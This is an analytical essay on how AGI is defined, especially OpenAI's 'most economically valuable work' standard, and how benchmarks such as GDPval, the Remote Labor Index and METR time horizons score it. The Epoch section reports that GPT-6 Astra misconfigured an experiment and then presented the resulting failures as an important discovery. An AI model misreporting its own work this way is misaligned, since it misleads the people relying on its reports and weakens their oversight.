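People at Anthropic often prefer other terms to AGI. Todd quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "a country of geniuses in a datacentre", which compares AI with talented people and doesn't depend on pay. But its co-founder Ben Mann uses a work-based test, the "Economic Turing Test", which *Pathways to AGI* describes. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann considers AI transformative once agents can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay.

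Mann's test combines Turing's hidden identity with Nilsson's list of jobs. It is more precise than OpenAI's definition because it sets a percentage and specifies how to count toward it. It also separates ability from prejudice, since an employer who doesn't know she is dealing with a machine can't reject it for being one. But the test is limited to remote jobs, because an agent can't hide its identity in person.

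Microsoft's wording has varied. In November 2025 Suleyman wrote that people often see AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance "at all tasks", which is stricter than OpenAI's "most" and does not single out paid work. By February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he expected AI to reach human-level performance on "most, if not all professional tasks" and to automate most computer work within 18 months.

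Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* distinguishes the company's plan from that of others in the industry who want to direct superintelligence "towards automating all valuable work". It names no rival, but the phrase is close to OpenAI's. According to Osmonbekov (2026), when Mark Zuckerberg restated the plan in August 2026, he described an agent working "24/7 on your behalf". His examples included sleeping, lifting weights and baking cookies with one's daughter, none of which is a job. Meta makes most of its money from advertising to consumers, so this goal suits its business about as well as a goal based on economically valuable work suits a company that sells AI to employers.

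### One model, several verdicts

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the criterion. The table also includes the consulting firm Forrester, whose *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) concluded that Astra met Forrester's own definition. That definition requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is almost the opposite of "highly autonomous". The GDPval entry comes from an October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's puzzle scores.

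| Criterion | Evidence | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person | Much weaker models have passed | Very probably, if this were enough |
| Reward in all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score | No verdict possible |
| Learning as efficiently as people | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize does not claim so |
| Google DeepMind's ten abilities | Published profiles are hypothetical | Unknown |
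| Psychometric profile | Published scores stop at GPT-5, with 57% | Unknown |
| Most economically valuable work | OpenAI reported no GDPval result | Unknown |
| Forrester's definition | Useful in one domain under supervision | Yes |

Several of these entries are blank because nobody has measured them. The most obvious gap is the psychometric score, for which the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer versions of Astra don't help with the other rows. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also required the special harness.

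In April 2026, Todd had checked the models of the time against four definitions: Google DeepMind's levels, the psychometric profile, OpenAI's definition, and one from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, which requires a system to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He concluded that no model met any of them. For OpenAI's definition, he asked whether you would prefer to hire an AI over a person for almost any job, and he thought the answer was clearly no. His evidence predates Astra, so it can't settle whether any model meets these definitions now.

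### Objections to the work-based definition

Critics can object that the Charter's definition ignores unpaid work, such as a parent's care for a child, unless its defenders assign that work an estimated price. Most rival definitions would not count this care properly either. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities because they want to measure mental ones, so a system could score 100% and be unable to bathe a baby. Excluding care because it is unpaid is harder to defend, since it implies a judgement about what matters.

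Critics also complain that the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. As machines take over some tasks, people find others, and Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that anyone testing the definition would face an ever-growing set. Fixing the list of jobs at a given year solves this, but machines would eventually be tested on jobs that no longer exist. Other tests change too. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later, by which time the foundation had introduced ARC-AGI-3. The foundation numbers its tests, though, so readers can still tell which version an old score refers to. Aguilera Briones points out that work-based definitions have no such record of versions.

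Another objection is that "economically valuable work" confuses what a machine can do with what it is doing in the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, uses a version of OpenAI's definition but avoids this confusion by separating three stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then companies put it into widely used products, and finally it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. These changes can be slow to appear. American factories, for example, took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show gains across the whole sector. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

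RAND solves the wording problem by making clear that AGI belongs to the first stage. Evidence is a harder problem because, as RAND acknowledges, controlled tests may not establish whether a system has the broad abilities that matter most.

The most political objection concerns who wrote the definition. *Pathways to AGI* calls the AI companies' definitions "political instruments" that direct attention to certain abilities and help justify the companies' business models. Aguilera Briones argues more cautiously that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it false. He compares it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which we would distrust. He recommends recording who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change the definition.

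OpenAI's definition met these standards better in late 2025, when its contract with Microsoft still required an expert panel to verify AGI, than it does now. But the objection also applies to other companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, and it doesn't apply to Nilsson, who had no product to sell when he proposed judging AI by paid jobs. The objection is a good reason for someone other than OpenAI to decide whether a model qualifies, but a weaker reason to reject work as the measure.

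Another objection is that economic value has little to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which has earned billions without being intelligent. This is a strong argument against the $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, but it is much weaker against the Charter's definition, because a phone does not outperform people at most of their work. A better example is the collection of narrow programs that could pass Nilsson's employment test.

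#### What the defenders say

Defenders of the work-based definition can reply that people mostly care about AGI because of what it would do. Todd argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person is still a tool that makes people more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an additional worker, and could lead to explosive growth or to people losing control. If so, an AI that can replace workers would have different effects from earlier AI, whether or not psychologists would call it intelligent.

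Aguilera Briones describes a similar defence of judging AI by performance. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid occupations, demanding further proof of generality can look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact". He thinks the defence has some force, but that whoever chooses the tasks can influence the result.

This defence is sound but incomplete. Work is one of the main things at stake, and most adults would notice if machines could do theirs. But society also cares about abilities that have little to do with the share of jobs a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could create a pandemic or attack power grids among the kinds that might arrive before AGI. RAND's researchers also warn that dangerous abilities may come before AGI, however it is defined. A government that started worrying about these abilities only when machines outperformed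 people at most valuable work would probably be too late.

### How far the definition has spread, and why

The definition has spread furthest among AI companies, forecasters, journalists and policy researchers, such as those at RAND, a nonprofit. But two of the best-known AI laws use other criteria. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines by their generality and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also relies on a computing threshold.

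Lawmakers have practical reasons to prefer such thresholds. A developer can tell before releasing a model how much computing it used, but nobody knows what share of the economy's work the model can do. RAND's researchers note that computing is comparatively easy to observe, although it is a crude guide to ability and companies may try to stay just below the limit.

Any account of why the definition became so popular elsewhere is partly guesswork, since people who repeat a phrase seldom explain why they chose it. Ease of explanation must have helped. Todd reports that only about 10% of the public, and 70% of people at the largest AI conference, seemed to know what AGI stands for. Such an audience knows what a job is but will not follow a sum over all computable environments. But Google DeepMind's wording is just as short, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

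The definition also suits investors, who want a return, and policymakers, who already have statistics on jobs and wages. RAND's researchers chose their version because it emphasises "measurable task performance". The evidence about investors is mixed, however. When Microsoft had $10 billion at stake in 2023, it also wanted a profit figure, which suggests that investors were interested in the Charter's definition but less confident in relying on it.

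OpenAI's prominence is probably the most important reason. Its definition was more than four years old when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gained 100 million users within two months. Journalists who needed to explain what the company was trying to build could quote its definition. They still use it in stories about other things. The EconoTimes article on Astra's puzzle scores opens by noting that the scores don't settle whether the model meets the economic standard in OpenAI's definition. If a small university group had written the same sentence in 2018, it would likely have had about as little influence as Nilsson's article.

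The other criteria also had disadvantages that made them less likely to spread. Turing's test lost its appeal once models passed it, and Legg and Hutter's formula never became a usable test. Chollet's definition appeared a year after OpenAI's Charter, and people know it mainly through puzzles that models have now solved. The Google DeepMind levels came out in 2023 and the psychometric profile in 2025, when the Charter's definition was already familiar.

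The difficulty of testing OpenAI's definition may have helped it last. Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably criticize the definition for this, because a goal that nobody can measure is a poor guide to progress. But each time a model beat the Turing test or an ARC puzzle, people could see that it still couldn't do most jobs, and they took the test less seriously. The work-based definition hasn't been discredited in this way, because nobody has yet tested a model on most economically valuable work.

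## How do benchmarks turn the definition into a score?

Nobody can test a model on all economically valuable work, so researchers test it on a sample of tasks and report how often it does well enough. To get a single number, they have to settle much of what OpenAI's Charter leaves open: which tasks to use, how much each one counts, which people to compare the model with, and what "well enough" means. These choices greatly affect the score. In late 2025, GPT-5 beat experienced professionals on 39% of the tasks in one benchmark but completed only 1.7% of the projects in another.

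### SWE-Lancer

In February 2025, OpenAI researchers published SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 programming tasks from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Clients had paid a total of more than $1 million for this work, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

With real prices, researchers don't have to guess what a task is worth. They can add up the prices of the tasks a model completes, which comes closer to measuring "economically valuable work" than counting every task equally. But a price on Upwork is only what one client agreed to pay one freelancer. A freelancer might be paid $200 to fix a fault that costs an online shop thousands of dollars a day.

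SWE-Lancer also covers only programming. A model with a perfect score could do a lot of freelance software work but might be useless to an accountant or an estate agent.

### GDPval

OpenAI presents GDPval as the next step after SWE-Lancer, with tasks from many occupations instead of one. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks in O\*NET as digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

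Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a possible client, using a price spreadsheet and international standards found online. A professional needs about seven hours for the average task, and the longest take weeks.

GDPval uses pay to select occupations but not to weight them. The main results come from 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so a large, well-paid occupation has no more influence on the score than a small one. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues called the tasks "knowledge-work tasks", which is more accurate than the original wording because the sample leaves out manual work.

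Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET is a mistake, because AI's effects are so uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark omits government and real estate and includes chip design, quantitative trading and AI research. This selection makes sense for tracking what the newest models are good for, but a sample that favours the work where AI matters most can't show whether AI outperforms people at *most* work.

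To grade GDPval, an expert in the relevant occupation looks at the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes over an hour, and graders agree only 71% of the time, so the result often depends on who does the grading. Removing the labels did not fully hide who had done the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

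In the first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. Another version of GPT-5.2 scored 71%, but with only 50% wins. The two versions look almost equal if ties count, but they are ten points apart on wins alone, which is the measure that fits OpenAI's own standard of outperforming people.

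GDPval's win rate counts every loss the same, whether the model's work was usable or dangerous. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They thought it was better in 23% of cases and bad or catastrophic in about 29%, with catastrophic work making up about 3% of all cases reviewed. "Catastrophic" meant that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, as a wrong diagnosis would be.

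### What it costs to check the work

The win rate alone doesn't show how much time a model would save, because somebody has to find out whether its work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the task herself if she isn't satisfied. On average, this takes her

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time she needs to review its work, H is the time she would need to do the task herself, and w is the model's win rate. She always spends M and R, but spends H only when the model fails.

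Suppose she would need 400 minutes to do the task and 100 minutes to review the model's attempt, and the model takes negligible time.

| Win rate | Expected time | Saving compared with 400 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 minutes | None; she loses 100 minutes |
| 25% | 400 minutes | None |
| 50% | 300 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 80% | 180 minutes | 220 minutes |
| 100% | 100 minutes | 300 minutes |

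The model saves time only if its win rate is greater than R divided by H, which is 25% in this example. On the 220 actual tasks, the threshold was about 27%, because experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review a model's attempt. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and by this calculation an expert who tried it first would have worked at 0.87 times her normal speed. GPT-5 won 39% and would have raised her speed to 1.12 times normal. If she had accepted GPT-5's output without reviewing it, she would have worked 90 times as fast as normal.

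The calculation is strict in one way, since the expert redoes the task even when the model's work ties with a professional's. GPT-5.2 Pro wins 60% of the time, so the 400-minute task would take 260 minutes. If the expert also accepted the model's work in the 14% of cases that tie, the task would take 204 minutes.

She could also try the model again instead of doing the task herself. If she could keep trying until it succeeded, her expected time would fall to (M + R)/w, or 200 minutes at a win rate of 50%. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think the chance would probably rise, because she would adjust her instructions. But a model that has misinterpreted a task once may well do so again.

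More importantly, the formula leaves out mistakes the expert misses. Suppose one task in 100 contains an error she misses, which later takes 200 hours to fix. This adds 120 minutes to the average task, more than half of what she saves at a win rate of 80%. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They also leave out the time people normally spend reviewing a professional's work, and this omission makes the model look worse by comparison.

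However good the model becomes, the expected time can't fall below the 100 minutes the expert spends on review. In Feng and colleagues' terms, an expert who still reviews everything is at least an approver. To save more than three quarters of her time, she has to review faster, check only some of the work, or stop checking. An employer who wants to replace her completely has to let the work go unchecked, and a high win rate doesn't show that this would be safe.

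### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how far AI could automate whole projects, rather than how well it did typical office tasks such as writing and web searches. They thought GDPval's results showed great potential for AI to augment human work but left open whether it could automate entire projects.

The Remote Labor Index uses past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, usually with the original instructions and files, and some projects from elsewhere. After checking and cleaning, it contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including video editing, architecture, product design and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. One public example requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing the earbuds' features.

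The human standard is the freelancer's work. This is a more ordinary standard than GDPval's, though the freelancers had worked over 2,300 hours on Upwork on average. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The project counts as automated if most of them think the AI's work is at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that the AI automates.

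The first results, in October 2025, were very low. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth less than average, so Manus earned only 1.2% of the money, or $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

About 46% of the AI systems' work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some work had more than one of these problems. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Scores have since risen quickly.

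| Date | Best model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the November result when it released Fable 5.2. The best score rose from six projects to about 99 in thirteen months. In Anthropic's comparison, the leading model was well ahead of its nearest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%.

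Some of this progress came from better software around the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The organisers later extended the time limit considerably and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so much of the later increase must have come from the models themselves.

The grading may also have become harder. Evaluators took 11 minutes per project on average and agreed 94% of the time. That rate seems very high for judging design and video, but some failures, such as corrupted files, are easy to agree on. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI produced more complex work, and suggested that evaluators might then need more experience and time. Now that four projects in ten succeed, many more decisions are presumably close.

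### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, tested models on the same tasks, and looked at how success fell as the tasks got longer.

They chose 170 tasks to represent the skills needed for software engineering and AI research, not to represent the economy:

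- 66 very short steps, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program, which take a person between one and 30 seconds.
- 97 software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours.
- Seven research engineering problems of eight hours each.

Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how sharply success falls on longer tasks. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. So when a task is as long as the model's horizon, the part in brackets is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success.

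OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the paper, which means it failed about half of the tasks that take people that long. For an 80% chance of success, the tasks had to be four to six times shorter, or roughly 18 to 28 minutes. An employer who needs 99% reliability would have to give it even shorter tasks, but Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure how short.

The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. By early 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This estimate is very uncertain because METR has few tasks that long, and often has to estimate how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. In May 2026 METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview, but that was an 80% horizon, so it can't be compared directly with the 12-hour estimate.

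The result also depends on which humans METR times. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A model that can do a contractor's ten-hour task may therefore be doing a task that an employee who knows the software would finish in two hours or less. This matters for labour substitution because the person an employer would replace often already knows the systems they work on.

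Equal proportional increases in an AI model's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises much more steeply above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

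Kwa and colleagues used the trend to forecast when models would reach a horizon of one month of working time, with a central estimate of mid-2029. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to become useful, so a model that could do month-long tasks might be able to learn a job the way they do. But they note that the forecast covers only software tasks. Converting a horizon into a share of economically valuable work would require knowing much more about how other jobs differ from software.

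### What the benchmarks have in common

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 mostly digital occupations | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Software and AI research |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | From one second to 30 hours |
| Human standard | An expert's work | A freelancer's work | A score based on what skilled people achieved |
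| Grading | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators | Automatic |
| First results | 47.6% | 2.5% | 110 minutes |
| Later results | 74%, February 2026 | 41.3%, November 2026 | About 12 hours, early 2026 |

In each benchmark, the model receives a fairly complete description of the task and has to produce one finished result. It can't consult a colleague or ask the client what they meant. These conditions let every model take the same test, but they leave out some of the hardest parts of most jobs.

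Much of the work in a task is defining it. When a manager says that sales look odd this month, an analyst has to work out what is bothering him, find the right data and decide what would count as an answer. On GDPval, somebody has usually done this before the model starts. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this preparation mattered by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

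APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, is an exception to these tidy conditions. It gives models tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, in folders that also contain duplicate files and half-finished work for other clients. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, well below GDPval's 74%, although its tasks take people only about two hours. The extra files are probably not the only reason for the lower score, since the task creators also revised the tasks to be hard for models.

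Asking for one finished result excludes ongoing work and work that nobody can judge straight away. Mazeika and colleagues left out search engine optimisation, for example, because an evaluator would have to wait to see whether it worked, tutoring because it requires a client, and project management because it requires a team. They acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still be worse than people at these kinds of work. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, specialised company software or knowledge that experts can't easily write down.

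METR's automatic grading limits its tasks to ones whose success a computer can check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, also works best on such tasks. METR's results may therefore overstate how well models do at work that is harder to check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the less messy ones. This suggests that messiness may delay automation without preventing it, though even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic score.

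Each benchmark compares AI working alone with people working without it, as the AI Futures Project's milestones do, so none of them shows whether people and AI would do better together. Patwardhan and colleagues' work is a partial exception because it calculates the cost savings from people working with a model, but they didn't observe anyone doing so.

Brand and Burnham still expect the scores to rise as models become more useful in practice. But they think even models with near-perfect scores would be more like assistants for separate tasks than replacements for whole jobs. People in these occupations would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do.

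### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to make its tests more like a real job by giving models its own staff's work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tested whether AI agents could do his tasks. The agents failed every task, but he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then built a larger test from work its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research. The models must gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades them by the standards it applies to its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average.

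Hong and colleagues consider a score of 65% a failed task, because Epoch would reject the work or send it back if an employee had submitted it. The score therefore doesn't mean that these models could do 65% of the work. The models may also have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could carry out.

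One failure shows why the missing 35% can matter more than the rest. While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the final report could have believed it.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for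 anyone hoping to replace the human reviewer with another model.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are almost equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One reason is that an index can hide differences between kinds of ability. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier version of Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall because of its record mathematics score, but behind on software. Epoch's staff need good judgement and clear graphs more often than they need to solve hard mathematics problems.

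Hong and colleagues give more general reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. Researchers often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare them with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, much as schools teach to an exam. In Epoch's test, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1, for example, produced a cluttered graphic even though it had many of Epoch's graphics as a guide.

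In the same month, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, but none of Epoch's tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Freelancers usually get a self-contained brief, and a client can accept work that isn't exactly what she would have done herself. An employee has to know what the organisation cares about, including things nobody wrote down.

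Epoch's test covers one small organisation whose staff do research, so it can't replace a broad sample of the economy, and Epoch's employees may have unusually high standards. Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do. It dropped one that involved making simple charts because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, models could continue to fail every task on the test even while they take over more of the work.

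### Have high scores led to substitution?

That chart-making step is a small but clear case of labour substitution. It happened when a model became reliable enough that people no longer had to redo its work. Hong and colleagues expect many more cases as models become this reliable at other tasks. So far, though, they find that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

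Adoption lags well behind benchmark scores. Fortune, citing Census Bureau surveys, reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Even this figure overstates how many businesses have replaced workers with AI, because a business counts as a user if a single employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

There is also no obvious jump in output per hour of work. In the third quarter of 2026, US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already doing a large share of people's work at a small fraction of the cost, output per hour should be rising faster.

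Programming is a good place to look for an effect, because models are good at it and programmers adopted them early. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. This is roughly what the GDPval formula predicts. When writing code becomes very fast, the remaining time goes mostly into deciding what to build, checking it and fixing it, and a faster model can't remove those steps by itself.

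The evidence on employment is harder to interpret. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. Economists would expect workers' share to fall if machines were replacing people, but it could also fall because profits rose for other reasons. The figure also doesn't measure how many people lost jobs to AI.

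There are two possible explanations for the gap between the scores and the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that economic statistics lag behind capability because adoption is slow. If so, the scores are an early sign of economic effects to come. The other explanation is that the benchmarks leave out much of what makes people worth employing, in which case even AI systems with very high scores might not replace many workers.

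Both explanations are probably partly right. Slow adoption can't explain why the models failed every one of Epoch's tasks, since Epoch knows these systems well and was actively trying to use them. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly calls a model he greatly admires "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. But the benchmarks' omissions can't explain everything either, because many businesses don't yet use AI even for the tasks it does well.

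High scores should lead to substitution soonest in freelance projects. A client who buys a logo or an edited video is buying one finished piece of work, so the freelancer has no larger job to keep. If an AI's version is acceptable and costs less, the client has little reason to hire anyone. However, the best published score was only 15.8% in July 2026 and didn't reach 41.3% until November, so any effect on freelancers' incomes has hardly had time to appear.

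## Does the definition steer research towards replacing people?

Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI systems on work that people already do, without human help. Some critics think that defining AGI by paid work also biases research towards systems that replace workers, and that laboratories would build fewer of them under a different definition.

OpenAI defines AGI by work and also builds systems that do work, but this doesn't prove that the definition steers its research. The company might have chosen the definition because it already planned to automate work, or investors' hopes might explain both. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million either on teaching a model to run a payroll unaided or on making payroll clerks twice as fast. Only the unaided system would bring it closer to AGI in OpenAI's sense. The definition has steered the laboratory's research if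 it builds that system for this reason, but not if it does so because customers would pay more.

### The Turing Trap

The best-known warning about substitution is *The Turing Trap* (2022), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. He argues that workers whom machines augment can insist on a share of what they produce because they are still indispensable, while workers whom machines can replace lose that bargaining power. A government could still give the replaced workers a share of the wealth, but they could do little to stop a later government from taking it away. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who had lost their power would have no way to regain it.

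Part of the argument is that software changes who owns knowledge. An employer has to keep paying an experienced engineer because what she knows is in her head. Once software contains the same knowledge, the employer can own it, copy it and do without her.

Brynjolfsson also thinks that automation creates less value than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. Pots and tunics would have cost almost nothing, but machines would have treated patients by bleeding them, just as doctors did. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Daedalus's machines would nearly have met OpenAI's definition, which does not include making new kinds of work possible.

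Brynjolfsson puts some of the blame on how researchers described their goal. In the article that proposed the employment test, Nilsson contrasted "strong AI", the pursuit of human-level machines, with "weak AI", which tries to build machines that help people. Brynjolfsson finds it unsurprising, given those names, that many of the best researchers went to work on strong AI. This is the part of his essay closest to the claim that the definition steers research. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no evidence about why those researchers chose their projects.

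Existing human tasks also make convenient research goals. A professor who asks a student to match a human ability with a machine already knows that the goal is possible and useful, whereas it is hard to think of a valuable new task that neither people nor machines have ever done. A work-based definition makes choosing a goal even easier, because O\*NET already lists thousands of tasks.

The other incentives Brynjolfsson describes would exist even if OpenAI had defined AGI by how efficiently a system learns. Labour is the largest cost at most companies, and a manager can replace a person with a machine at one task without reorganising the business, and can easily measure the saving. American taxes also favour machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company with no employees pays no payroll tax. So even if Brynjolfsson is right that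 there is too much automation, the definition could be responsible for only part of it.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, has long argued that incentives affect which technologies people invent as well as how many. With Pascual Restrepo, he has warned about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace workers but barely raises productivity. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) describes Acemoglu, his coauthor Simon Johnson and Brynjolfsson as agreeing that society can influence the path AI takes. For example, a government could give tax breaks or research funding to tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, and this wouldn't require anyone to change the definition of AGI.

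### AGI as a goal for research

Other critics object to the goal itself. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues criticise the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields, a goal they describe in nearly the Charter's words. They argue that this pursuit rewards copying people over helping them and concentrates power among a small group of engineers. They would rather funders supported many approaches that help people work together, as personal computers and the internet have done.

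Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up AGI as its main goal, however it is defined. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including a false impression that researchers agree on what they are trying to build. They use OpenAI's definition as an example of what they call the "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of incentives or luck rather than its merit.

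The AI field has spent a long time on the wrong thing before. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, for decades while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow rules that people write. Deep learning recovered partly because chips that suited it had become widely available. This example doesn't show that a definition was to blame, though. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also write that the economic definition "helps guide the engineering decisions of OpenAI", but they don't identify any decision that it guided.

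They are also dissatisfied with the alternatives to OpenAI's definition. They criticise Legg and Hutter's formula for treating intelligence as if it involved no value judgements, and they worry that Chollet's ARC puzzles have become another contest for high scores. They prefer many specific goals, chosen with more input from other disciplines and the people AI affects. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

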